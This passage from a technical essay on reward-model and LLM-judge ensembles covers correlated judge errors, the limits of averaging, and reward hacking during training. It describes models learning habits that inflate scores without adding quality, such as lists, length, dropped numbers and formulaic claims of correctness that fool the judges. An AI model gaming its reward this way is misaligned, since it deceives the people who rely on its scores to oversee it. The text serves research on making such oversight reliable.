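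Majka and El-Mhamdi call for measurements of how often real verifiers have such tails, which is still an open question. The construction also requires scores with no upper limit. If a developer limits every score to between 0 and 10 before averaging, one faulty verifier out of nine can raise the mean by at most about 1.1 points.

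## Shared errors: finding how many independent verifiers an ensemble contains

The correlation of 0.391 in the worked examples above comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli had nine language models from seven families judge the same 1,000 items and compared their mistakes. A developer can do the same with her own ensemble if she has some items with known answers.

### Measuring the effective number

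The procedure has five steps:

1. Every verifier scores the same items. A few hundred may be enough, since Kohli's estimate settled down after 200 to 300.
2. The developer subtracts the known quality from each score to get the errors. If the verifiers only give verdicts, she writes 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one.
3. She correlates the errors of every pair of verifiers and averages the results to get $\rho$.
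4. She computes the effective number of verifiers, $J_{\text{eff}} = J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$.
5. She works out how accurate the ensemble would be if its members erred independently, and compares this with its real accuracy.

The formula in step 4 divides one verifier's error variance by that of the mean. As $J$ grows, it approaches a ceiling of $1/\rho$.

For right-or-wrong verdicts, suppose two verifiers err on shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the items and both err on a share $p_{12}$. Their errors then correlate at

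$$\rho_{12} = \frac{p_{12} - p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}.$$

Two judges who are each wrong on 30% of items would both be wrong on 9% if their errors were independent. If both are wrong on 17%, the correlation between their errors is (0.17 − 0.09)/0.21, or 0.38.

Kohli's nine judges read two sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label counted as correct. The judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of items. Across the 36 pairs of judges, the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.161 to 0.603, with a mean of 0.391. This gives an effective number of votes of 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). Adding more judges with the same mean correlation could raise it to at most about 2.6. Five of the judges already provide 1.96 effective votes on average.

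To estimate how accurate the panel would be if its judges erred independently, Kohli recorded how often each judge gave each label, separately for each correct answer and for three levels of disagreement among the people. A simulation then drew each judge's vote independently from these frequencies. The simulated panel was right on about 94% of items, but the real one was right on only 72.0%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if they erred independently. They were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9% of those, compared with an expected 0.02%.

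The effective number of independent judges fits the panel's accuracy well. The average judge was right on 67.5% of items, and a majority vote of three independent judges with that average accuracy would be right on at least 75%. The panel was right on 72.0%, which is between the two.

Kohli repeated the test on two other sets of sentence-inference items and on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers:

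| Items | Effective judges out of nine | Panel | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (the set above) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the sampling temperature barely changed the effective number of independent judges on MNLI. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

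Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. On 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, fewer than half of the people had chosen the "correct" label. But ambiguity can't explain most of the result. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number of judges was still only 2.67. Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing at random from the labels people had given each item. These panels had 4.0 to 5.8 effective members, even though people divide over the same ambiguous items.

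Best-of-K selection depends on how verifiers' errors correlate across drafts for the same prompt. Kohli's correlation is across unrelated items, so it is only a rough guide. A developer who plans to select among drafts should score several per prompt and subtract each verifier's average error on that prompt before correlating the errors.

Afrin and Shihab made this kind of estimate for a panel of four reward models from three families and found about 1.5 effective judges (1.56 on answers by one small language model and 1.49 on answers by another). They had no known answers for this test, so they used a fifth reward model's scores as the measure of quality. This probably makes the estimate too low, because when the fifth model underrates an answer, all four judges appear to overrate it, and its error looks like one they share.

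Errors in the reference can make judges look much less independent than they are. Suppose four judges have errors of variance 1 that correlate at 0.3, so they are equivalent to about 2.1 independent judges. If the reference has an independent error of variance 0.5, each judge's measured error has variance 1.5 and each pair has a covariance of 0.8. The measured correlation is therefore 0.53, and the four judges appear equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges.

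A similar problem affects forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were known. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, which would make the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. However, the paper measures error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, and outcomes are partly luck, so errors can correlate even when the forecasters share no mistake. For example, three perfect forecasters would all give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads, and all would have the same error once it landed.

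### When every verifier fails at once

The effective number of verifiers describes the variance of the mean, but it doesn't determine how often all the verifiers are wrong together, and search favours those cases.

Ensembles with the same effective number of verifiers can differ in how often all their verifiers are wrong at once. Suppose three verifiers are each wrong half the time and every pair of errors is uncorrelated, so the effective number is 3. If the errors are fully independent, all three verifiers are wrong on one item in eight. If the number of wrong verdicts on an item is instead always odd, either exactly one verifier errs or all three do. When these four possible patterns are equally common, each verifier is still wrong half the time and each pair is still uncorrelated, but all three are wrong on one item in four. If the number of wrong verdicts is always even, again with four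 equally common patterns, the three are never all wrong.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general result for three or more models and measures how much it matters. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). The pool included recent models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A statistical model with normally distributed difficulties, fitted to the pairwise correlations, predicted that all the models would fail on only 2.3% of problems.

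Chen explains the excess with a simple mixture. With probability $\pi$ a problem defeats every model, and otherwise each of $m$ models fails independently with probability $\alpha_0$. The chance that all fail is then

$$\beta(m) = \pi + (1-\pi)\,\alpha_0^m.$$

Adding models shrinks the second term but does not change $\pi$. With $\pi = 0.05$ and $\alpha_0 = 0.3$, three models all fail on 7.6% of problems, and nine models all fail on 5.0%. Adding more models does not noticeably lower that rate.

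An analyst can also use the wrong correlation. The plain correlation of the models' 0/1 errors was 0.53. Chen first put this number into the normal model, which predicted that all 67 models would fail together on only 0.16% of problems. The normal model assumes a hidden continuous quantity behind each right or wrong answer, and the correct input is the correlation between these quantities, which was 0.78. The plain correlation is still the right one for calculating the effective number, because the formula for that number is based on the variance of the average vote.

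The format of the questions mattered as well. When 79 graduate-level science questions were multiple-choice, there was none that every model got wrong. Without the answer options, every model failed on 10 of them. One likely reason is that in a large pool, some model will usually guess the right option. A multiple-choice test may therefore make an ensemble look safer than it would be on open-ended work. (A panel of five language models graded the open-ended answers, so the 10 may include some grading errors.)

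### Similar mistakes in models from different companies

Chen's models were solving problems, whereas a verifier judges someone else's solution. The two tasks are related because a judge that would make a mistake itself is likely to accept it from others. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used some models' answers as the answer key to grade other models. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

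They also measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. For 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if the models chose wrong options at random. For 349 models on a set with up to ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

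More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company. On the four-option questions, their regression predicts a shared-error rate of 60% for two models of average accuracy and 74% for two that are each one standard deviation better. Coming from the same company adds about 2 points. Faulty answer keys could explain part of the trend, since two good models that answer a mislabelled question correctly count as sharing an error. Tempting wrong options could also contribute, because models that rule out the obviously wrong options have fewer left to choose from.

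Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They start from the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Their measure compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

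The similarity measure uses the probability that each model gives to each option, and a value of zero means the models are no more similar than expected by chance. For example, two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 65% by chance. If they agree on 75%, the measure is 0.28 (treating each model as certain of its answers). Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared models of similar accuracy from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

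In a separate test, nine judges graded free-text answers by 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. They gave higher grades to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen judge accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a larger Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% versus 41%). Developers training an assistant should therefore include its own outputs among the test items, since judges similar to it may miss its mistakes more often than those of other models.

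### Where shared errors come from

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that models from different companies err together because they learn from much of the same public internet, go through similar human-feedback training, and have similar architectures. The study does not test these explanations against one another.

Verifiers built on the same base model have even more in common, but choosing verifiers from different companies doesn't reliably solve the problem. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same company correlated at about 0.44 on average, and pairs from different companies at 0.39. The three highest correlations were all between companies, and the highest was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini and Llama 4 Scout correlated at only 0.161. The most accurate judges also tended to fail on the same items. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family,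 the seven remaining judges had an effective number of 1.93, compared with 2.09 for an average group of seven.

Surface features are another source of shared errors. *CARE* (2026) links some of the judges' common influences to length, style and readability. Shared errors can also lean towards a particular answer. On the 51 items that all of Kohli's judges got wrong, about half of the mistakes were false reports of a contradiction.

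Verifiers can also share errors because they work from the same instructions. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a developer writes a list of criteria and language models grade each output against it. Suppose a rubric for the date function covers correct output, clear names and sensible error messages, but not two-digit years. Nine judges from nine companies can all apply it perfectly and still overrate a draft that misreads "03/04/25". The measurement in step 2 can miss this shared error. If the "known" grades come from people who applied the same rubric, those grades are too high for the same reason, and the error cancels out when the judges' grades are compared with them.

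In each run, Kohli gave all nine judges the same version of the prompt, so rewording it between runs does not establish how much shared instructions contribute to shared errors. A more direct test would be to give different judges rubrics written by different authors, then check whether errors correlate more strongly between judges who share a rubric than between judges who don't.

Separate authors do not guarantee independence, however. Some software engineers had hoped to make critical systems reliable by having several teams write the same program and combining their outputs by vote. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million test inputs. Most programs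 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than independent failures would produce. As many as eight failed on the same input. Different programmers had made equivalent mistakes in the difficult parts of the task.

### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

Scores alone cannot reveal a shared error, as noted earlier, and Afrin and Shihab's proof of this takes only a few steps. Each score is $s_j(y) = q(y) + e_j(y)$. Take any function $h(y)$ of the draft, such as a bonus for heavy commenting. Now add it to the quality and subtract it from every verifier's error:

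$$q'(y) = q(y) + h(y), \qquad e'_j(y) = e_j(y) - h(y).$$

The new quality and errors add up to the old scores, because $h$ cancels:

$$q'(y) + e'_j(y) = q(y) + e_j(y) = s_j(y).$$

Since no score changes, nothing calculated from the scores can change either. That includes every disagreement between two verifiers, $s_j - s_k$, and every verifier's distance from the mean. But the error of the mean is now $\bar{e} - h$ instead of $\bar{e}$. (Afrin and Shihab require $h$ to average zero over the drafts, so that it can't simply be a change in general leniency.)

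When every verifier rewards heavily commented drafts, those drafts may actually be better, or the comments may add nothing and every verifier may overrate the drafts by the same amount. The scores are identical in both cases, so a developer needs outside information to tell which is true.

Verifiers can disagree less and still have a larger error in their mean score. If the errors consist of a shared part $c$ and independent parts $u_j$ of equal variance, the average squared distance of the $J$ scores from their mean is $\frac{J-1}{J}\text{Var}(u)$, which does not depend on $c$. Suppose a panel of nine verifiers has a shared error of variance 1 and independent errors of variance 0.1. Its disagreement is 0.09, and its mean has an error variance of 1.01. A second panel of nine has no shared error and independent errors of variance 1. Its disagreement is ten times as large, at 0.89, but its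 mean has an error variance of only 0.11.

### Checking against two measures of quality

The outside information usually contains errors too. Suppose a developer has a reference measure $r_1 = q + \eta_1$, where $\eta_1$ is an error unrelated to the verifiers' errors. Subtracting $r_1$ from the ensemble's mean score gives $\bar{e} - \eta_1$ (ignoring general leniency), which has variance $\text{Var}(\bar{e}) + \text{Var}(\eta_1)$. The reference's noise therefore inflates the estimate, as in the example with four judges above.

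A second measure $r_2 = q + \eta_2$, with an error unrelated to all the others, solves this problem. The developer subtracts each measure from the mean score separately and takes the covariance of the results:

$$\text{Cov}(\bar{e} - \eta_1,\ \bar{e} - \eta_2) = \text{Var}(\bar{e}).$$

Only $\bar{e}$ appears in both differences, so only its variance remains. Afrin and Shihab checked this in a simulation where the true variance was 0.625. As they raised the noise variance of the references from 0.25 to 1, the estimate from one reference rose from 0.87 to 1.63, while the estimate from two references stayed at about 0.62.

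The method requires references that are independent of the verifiers and of each other. If both references overrate comments just as the ensemble does, the shared error cancels out of both differences, and the covariance equals the variance of the independent part alone. A badly biased ensemble would then pass the check. Two more language models are therefore a poor choice of references. Afrin and Shihab recommend measures that work in different ways, such as an exact test program and a judge from outside the ensemble.

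Their experiment shows how hard such measures are to find. They compared two outside reward models from different families. The models' rankings of answers correlated at 0.42 on school mathematics but at −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one was evidently a poor measure of quality on those prompts. They had hoped to use a programming benchmark as an exact reference, but the small model that wrote the answers solved none of the problems.

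Afrin and Shihab also used the two-measure method to build the guarantee that their 80 pairs of answers could not support. They take two answers to the same prompt and calculate the difference between their apparent errors, once with each reference. Half the product of these two differences, averaged over many pairs, estimates the variance of the mean's error. Subtracting one answer's error from the other's removes the verifiers' general leniency towards the prompt.

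For example, suppose drafts A and B of the date function have mean scores of 7 and 8, a hidden test suite gives them 7 and 5, and an experienced programmer gives them 7 and 6. The apparent errors differ by 3 when measured against the tests and by 2 when measured against the programmer's scores, so this pair contributes 3 × 2/2 = 3.

A guarantee needs an upper limit on the variance, and therefore an allowance for an unlucky sample. With scores between 0 and 1, each difference can lie anywhere from −2 to 2. For $m$ pairs and 97.5% confidence, the allowance is

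$$4\sqrt{\frac{\log 40}{2m}}.$$

For 80 pairs, the allowance is the 0.61 mentioned earlier, about 36 times the typical variance estimate of 0.017. It shrinks only with the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it to the size of that estimate takes about 1,300 times as many pairs, which gives the figure of 100,000.

Even that would not have produced a useful guarantee for choosing among 32 answers. An error variance of 0.017 could come from an ensemble that overrates 1.7% of answers by a full point and makes no other mistakes. There would then be a 42% chance that at least one of the 32 answers was overrated. The guarantee uses only the variance and range of the errors, so it cannot exclude such cases. At the 97.5% confidence level Afrin and Shihab chose, it would still permit the largest error possible on the scale, even if the variance were known exactly. A developer can estimate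 the effective number from a few hundred items but needs far more evidence to rule out rare shared errors.

### Whether better weights help

Researchers disagree about how much combining the same verifiers more cleverly can achieve. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* reports large gains from Weaver, a method that estimates each verifier's accuracy and weights its verdicts accordingly. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers, Weaver picked a correct one 86.2% of the time on average across reasoning and mathematics tasks. Saad-Falcon and Juravsky, in *Beyond Strict Verification*, put the improvement over plain averaging at 17.1%. *CARE* also reports more accurate scores than averaging or majority voting.

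Kohli found much smaller gains. Weighting judges by their accuracy raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%. A standard method that estimates the judges' error rates without known answers did best on AlphaNLI, where it closed 10.5% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI. Kohli concludes that stable methods close at most 11% of the gap.

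Much of the difference in results comes from how widely the verifiers varied in quality. Weaver combined 33 reward models and judges whose success rates differed by up to 37.5%, so the plain mean gave bad verifiers as much influence as good ones. Saad-Falcon and Juravsky found that weighting the verifiers using a large set of known answers could beat the plain mean by up to 11.2 points. Kohli's judges were much closer in quality, with error rates on MNLI between 28% and 36%, so reweighting could help less.

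Weaver measures its gain against a plain mean, whereas Kohli measures how close the panel comes to nine independent judges, so a method can do well on one comparison and badly on the other.

Weighting can do better than Kohli's figure of 11%, which describes only the methods tested. Giving all the weight to the best single judge would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Identifying that judge requires known answers, but so did two of the three methods tested. Chen's results also suggest that differences in quality matter. On harder questions, a majority vote of three models was on average 10 points less accurate than the best of the three. When Chen matched the models for accuracy, three different models beat three samples from the best one by 2.7 points.

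Neither result shows that weights can remove an error that all verifiers share equally. If the weights $w_j$ add up to 1, the combined error is

$$\sum_j w_j(c + u_j) = c + \sum_j w_j u_j,$$

and $c$ remains in full. Weights can reduce a shared error only if it affects some verifiers more than others. Suppose comments inflate one judge's score by $c$ and another's by $c/2$. Weights of −1 and 2 cancel the effect exactly, but they multiply the variance of the judges' independent errors by 5, compared with 0.5 for the plain mean. The developer also has to know how strongly comments affect each judge, and the identification proof rules out learning this from the scores without further assumptions.

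*CARE* makes such assumptions about how hidden influences act on the judges. Weaver, as Saad-Falcon and Juravsky describe it, makes the common assumption that the verifiers' verdicts are independent given whether the answer is correct. This can make it overconfident. Suppose half of all answers are correct and three verifiers, each right 80% of the time, all accept an answer. The answer is correct with probability 98.5% if the verifiers' errors are independent, but only 80% if the verifiers are copies of one another.

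The evidence for better weights is also weaker under optimisation. Weaver selects among many answers, so its gains extend to best-of-K. But the training runs failed when Saad-Falcon and Juravsky trained another model on preference data from a small model that had learned to imitate Weaver's scores. They attribute this to noise in the data. In Afrin and Shihab's best-of-32 test, CARE did no better than the plain mean.

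The items in Kohli's test were fixed in advance, and nobody searched for sentences that the judges would misread, so the 2.18 effective votes describe the panel on ordinary items, not on drafts chosen for their scores. In the earlier example of nine judges and 32 drafts, shared error accounted for about 0.67 of the 0.79 by which the judges overrated the winner. That calculation assumes that the correlation stays at 0.391 for winning drafts. A developer can check this by having people grade a sample of winning drafts and measuring the correlation again on those.

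## Extremal failure: outputs unlike those the verifiers were built on

Training also changes the outputs that verifiers have to score. The assistant learns to produce styles, lengths and formats that were rare in the outputs the reward model learned from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the result a reward-model generalisation gap, the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimised assistant's outputs. Held-out preference data cannot reveal this gap because they come from the same distribution as the training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same problem in statistical terms and lists repetitive, wordy and stylistically exaggerated text among the results.

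### Straight lines beyond their data

In machine learning, the model insufficiency described earlier often comes from underfitting. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a low-degree polynomial fitted to data from a region where the higher-order terms are small.

For the date function, let $x$ be the number of comments per ten lines of code, and suppose that true quality is

$$q(x) = x - 0.1x^2.$$

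The first comments help readers, but later ones add clutter. Quality peaks at 2.5 when every second line has a comment and falls back to zero when every line has one. Suppose also that the verifiers learned from code with at most one comment per ten lines, spread evenly between $x=0$ and $x=1$. The best straight-line fit to quality over that range is about $0.9x + 0.017$, and its error there is always less than 0.02, so a verifier that learned this line would look almost perfect on ordinary code.

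| Comments per ten lines | True quality | Mean score | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.47 | −0.01 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.82 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 4.52 | 2.02 |
| 10 | 0 | 9.02 | 9.02 |

Every extra comment raises the score, so an assistant trained to maximize the score ends up commenting on every line. Its output then scores about 9, but the true quality is 0. Averaging over 25 verifiers, or 25,000, doesn't reduce this error if they all fit the same straight line.

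Now suppose that the verifiers' fitted slopes vary independently around 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.5. At $x=10$, this spread gives a single verifier's score an error of about 5 points. Averaging 25 verifiers reduces that error to 1 point. It does not reduce the 9-point error from fitting a line to a curve, so the mean score is 9, give or take 1.

Slopes that differ this much would also cause errors of about 0.5 at $x=1$, which a developer would notice in ordinary testing. But verifiers can agree closely on ordinary drafts and still diverge beyond them. Suppose the true curve is quadratic, and each verifier fits a quadratic to 1,000 drafts whose grades contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Between $x=0$ and $x=1$, the fitted curves are off by less than 0.01 on average. At $x=10$, their errors have a standard deviation of 3.8, because data from such a narrow range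 give a very imprecise estimate of the curvature.

If each of 25 verifiers learned from its own 1,000 graded drafts, the mean's error at $x=10$ is about 0.8, so averaging works as well there as elsewhere. If all 25 learned from the same 1,000 graded drafts, they fit the same curve, and the mean's error is still 3.8. Averaging therefore helps at extremes only to the extent that verifiers extrapolate differently, and it cannot remove a bias their extrapolations share.

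*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for ensembles. It proves that if a proxy is close to the true reward on average over the original model's outputs, the gains from optimising the proxy carry over to the true reward. It then derives how fast the mean of several reward models converges, for example when the models come from different training runs.

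An average over the original model's outputs gives very little weight to outputs that the model almost never produces. Suppose one draft in a million has a comment on every line. The straight-line verifiers then have a root-mean-square error of only about 0.01, even though they overrate that draft by 9 points. Training to the optimum with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies each draft's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$. Fully commented drafts become 0.5% of the output with $\beta=1$ and 96% with $\beta=0.5$. A guarantee based on the original model's outputs must therefore become very loose as the penalty weakens.

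### Twenty-five reward models per task

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether real reward models extrapolate differently. It is still the main experiment on the question, although it used old reward models, which were versions of T5 (a language model from around 2020) with 220 million, 770 million or 3 billion parameters.

At each size, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 models from scratch with different random seeds. The seed determined the initial weights and which part of the text collection the model saw. For each task, they then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR), continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant (Helpfulness), and summarising news articles without contradicting them (XSum/NLI). The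 TL;DR and Helpfulness reward models learned from human preferences, and the XSum/NLI models learned from pairs of texts labelled for whether one follows from the other.

On held-out data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones predicted 71.4% of the human preferences on TL;DR, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores agreed much less on optimised outputs. When one of the largest models was used to pick the best of 64 summaries, the improvement over a random summary was 2.21 points by its own scores, 1.96 by those of reward models that shared its pretraining, and 1.68 by those of models with different pretraining.

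Some of the shortfall is due to chance in selection. But chance would not make models with the same pretraining as the selecting model give higher scores than the others, so they evidently share some of its errors. Two of the largest models with different pretraining chose the same summary out of 64 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two with the same pretraining.

Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five. In a pretrain ensemble, each member had different pretraining. In a fine-tune ensemble, the members shared their pretraining and differed only in the fine-tuning seed. A larger T5 reward model compared each ensemble's pick with an output from the model before optimisation. With the largest ensemble members, the picks won this often:

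| Ranking by | TL;DR, best of 64 | Helpfulness, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean of a fine-tune ensemble | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Mean of a pretrain ensemble | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Different pretraining raised the ensemble's advantage on TL;DR from 2.0 points to 4.7, and added less on Helpfulness. The T5 model that judged these comparisons was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the comparisons with PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those data. PaLM 2 also rated single reward models significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks, but on Helpfulness its ratings did not differ significantly between the kinds of ensemble.

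The plain mean was usually the best or nearly the best of the four rules tested; the others were the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. The more cautious rules were slightly better on TL;DR with the smaller reward models.

Reinforcement learning moved the outputs much further from their starting point. The table gives the scores from the larger T5 model on TL;DR as Eisenstein and colleagues weakened the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01:

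| Reward used in training | 770 million parameters | 220 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.51 → 1.43 | −0.46 → −1.78 |
| Mean of a fine-tune ensemble | 1.66 → 1.56 | −0.46 → −1.31 |
| Mean of a pretrain ensemble | 1.85 → 2.04 | −0.34 → −0.82 |

With the medium-sized reward models, only the pretrain ensemble still gained quality under the weaker penalty. With the smallest models, all three lost quality, though the pretrain ensemble lost the least. Evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more reward hacking than evaluation with the T5 judge, even with the largest reward models, so evaluation with a judge trained on the same preferences as the ensemble can miss part of the decline in quality.

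The reward models also disagreed more as training went on. Every 2,000 steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell, especially with a weak KL penalty and between reward models with different pretraining.

A developer could not rely on growing disagreement as an alarm, since reward models do not disagree about an error they share. The correlation could also fall harmlessly if training makes the summaries more alike, leaving fewer real differences in quality for the reward models to agree on.

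### Habits that survived the ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues looked through the trained models' outputs for large changes, then measured those changes during training runs that used the 770-million-parameter reward models. They compared single reward models with the mean of a pretrain ensemble.

On Helpfulness, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. After training, the share was about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members. On TL;DR, summaries trained on the ensemble doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post. On XSum/NLI, summaries became shorter and many of them lost their numbers. A summary without figures is less likely to contradict the article, and all the reward models rewarded this. That may explain why ensembles gained little on this task and why varying the pretraining made hardly any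 difference.

The preference data would have predicted some of these changes but not all. People preferred slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying, and training greatly exaggerated both, much as the straight line extends a small benefit of comments far beyond the data. But lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so a developer who watched only for features that people visibly preferred would not have thought to watch for lists. (A feature such as length or format can also raise the score without causing quality at all, which is a causal failure.)

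These measurements establish that the ensemble's members pushed the outputs in the same direction, but not how much each habit lowered quality. Some answers are better as lists, and Eisenstein and colleagues did not ask people to grade the effect of each habit separately.

They attribute this to ensembles estimating uncertainty well near the decision boundary but underestimating it far from the training data. Near the boundary, where a model is undecided between two verdicts, small differences between models change the verdict, so the models disagree. Far from it, a trend that all the models learned can outweigh those differences.

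Suppose two reward models have learned that people like longer answers, and $x$ measures how much longer an answer is than usual. One estimates the probability that people prefer the answer as $\sigma(x-0.5)$ and the other as $\sigma(x+0.5)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. At $x=0$ they give 38% and 62%. At $x=10$ both give more than 99.99%, although neither was trained on answers that long. Their raw scores still differ by 1 point, but those scores are around 10, so subtracting a penalty for disagreement would hardly change the ranking.

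The explanation fits the surviving habits, but Eisenstein and colleagues did not test it directly. They base it on a 2017 study of ensembles and suggest that other methods of estimating uncertainty could have the same problem if those methods ignore distance from the training data. According to Afrin and Shihab, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving had already found in 2022 that uncertainty estimated from disagreement between reward models was only weakly related to the ensemble's actual error. Gleave and Irving suspected that this was because all members started from the same pretrained model, which is one reason Eisenstein and colleagues varied the pretraining.

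### Newer reward models and judges

Repeating the full design with current models would be expensive because it requires pretraining each one several times. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, still relies on Eisenstein and colleagues for the limits of ensembles. Newer experiments test parts of their conclusion with other models, and none shows that averaging solves the problem.

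*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) reports the most direct test with language models as judges. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school mathematics without showing it the correct answers. A judge read each solution and answered "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". When the model judged its own solutions, their accuracy rose from about 30% to above 90%. With much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer" and many repetitions of the result.

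Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four judges: the model itself and fixed versions of Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral Nemo. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still fell late in training while the average reward rose. The model had found solution templates that most of the judges accepted even when the answer was wrong.

The ensemble did not prevent the decline, even though its average was stricter than a plain mean of probabilities. It averaged logarithms, so one judge's low probability could lower the result a lot. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the plain mean is about 75%, but the average logarithm corresponds to only 31%.

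This confirms the practical result with newer models from four families, but not necessarily the explanation. Rentschler and Roberts attribute the failure to acquiescence bias, a tendency to answer "Yes", and did not measure how far the solutions were from the judges' training data. One of the four judges was also the model being trained, so the panel was less independent than its size suggests.

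Reward models built on newer language models also gain from averaging, but by very different amounts. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, compared ensembles with their own method, InfoRM. An InfoRM reward model compresses each answer into a small internal representation $S$ before scoring it. Training favours representations that predict the human preference $Y$ and penalises other information about the answer $X$. The objective is

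$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable tells about another. The aim is to discard features that do not matter to people before the score can depend on them.

Miao and colleagues trained assistants with each kind of reward and had GPT-4 compare the answers. The table gives the share of helpfulness prompts on which the InfoRM assistant won outright, so a lower figure means a stronger competitor:

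| Model | Against one standard reward model | Against the mean of an ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.5% | 49.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 75.5% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.1% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.5% | 37.3% |

Ensembles did better against InfoRM than single reward models did in every row, but the difference ranged from 36 points with Qwen2.5 to 3 with Llama 3. InfoRM also won more often than it lost against each ensemble, so changing what one reward model learns helped more than averaging several standard ones. However, the comparison between ensembles and single models is indirect, and Miao and colleagues were testing their own method. On prompts about harmlessness, a single standard reward model with a KL penalty did better against InfoRM than any of the ensembles, as one would expect if much of the damage comes from outputs far from the starting point.

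A smaller experiment gives similar but weaker evidence. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained four reward models with 1.1 billion parameters and different random seeds. They compared ensembles of these models with a single reward model made by training several specialised sub-networks and merging them. Quality generally peaked higher in training with the merged model than with the ensembles, but it still declined afterwards. They measured quality with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may share the errors of all the methods. The reward models were also inaccurate to begin with. On one set of helpfulness comparisons, a single reward model matched human preferences only 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and the ensemble mean matched them 55.0% of the time.

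### Detecting the shift

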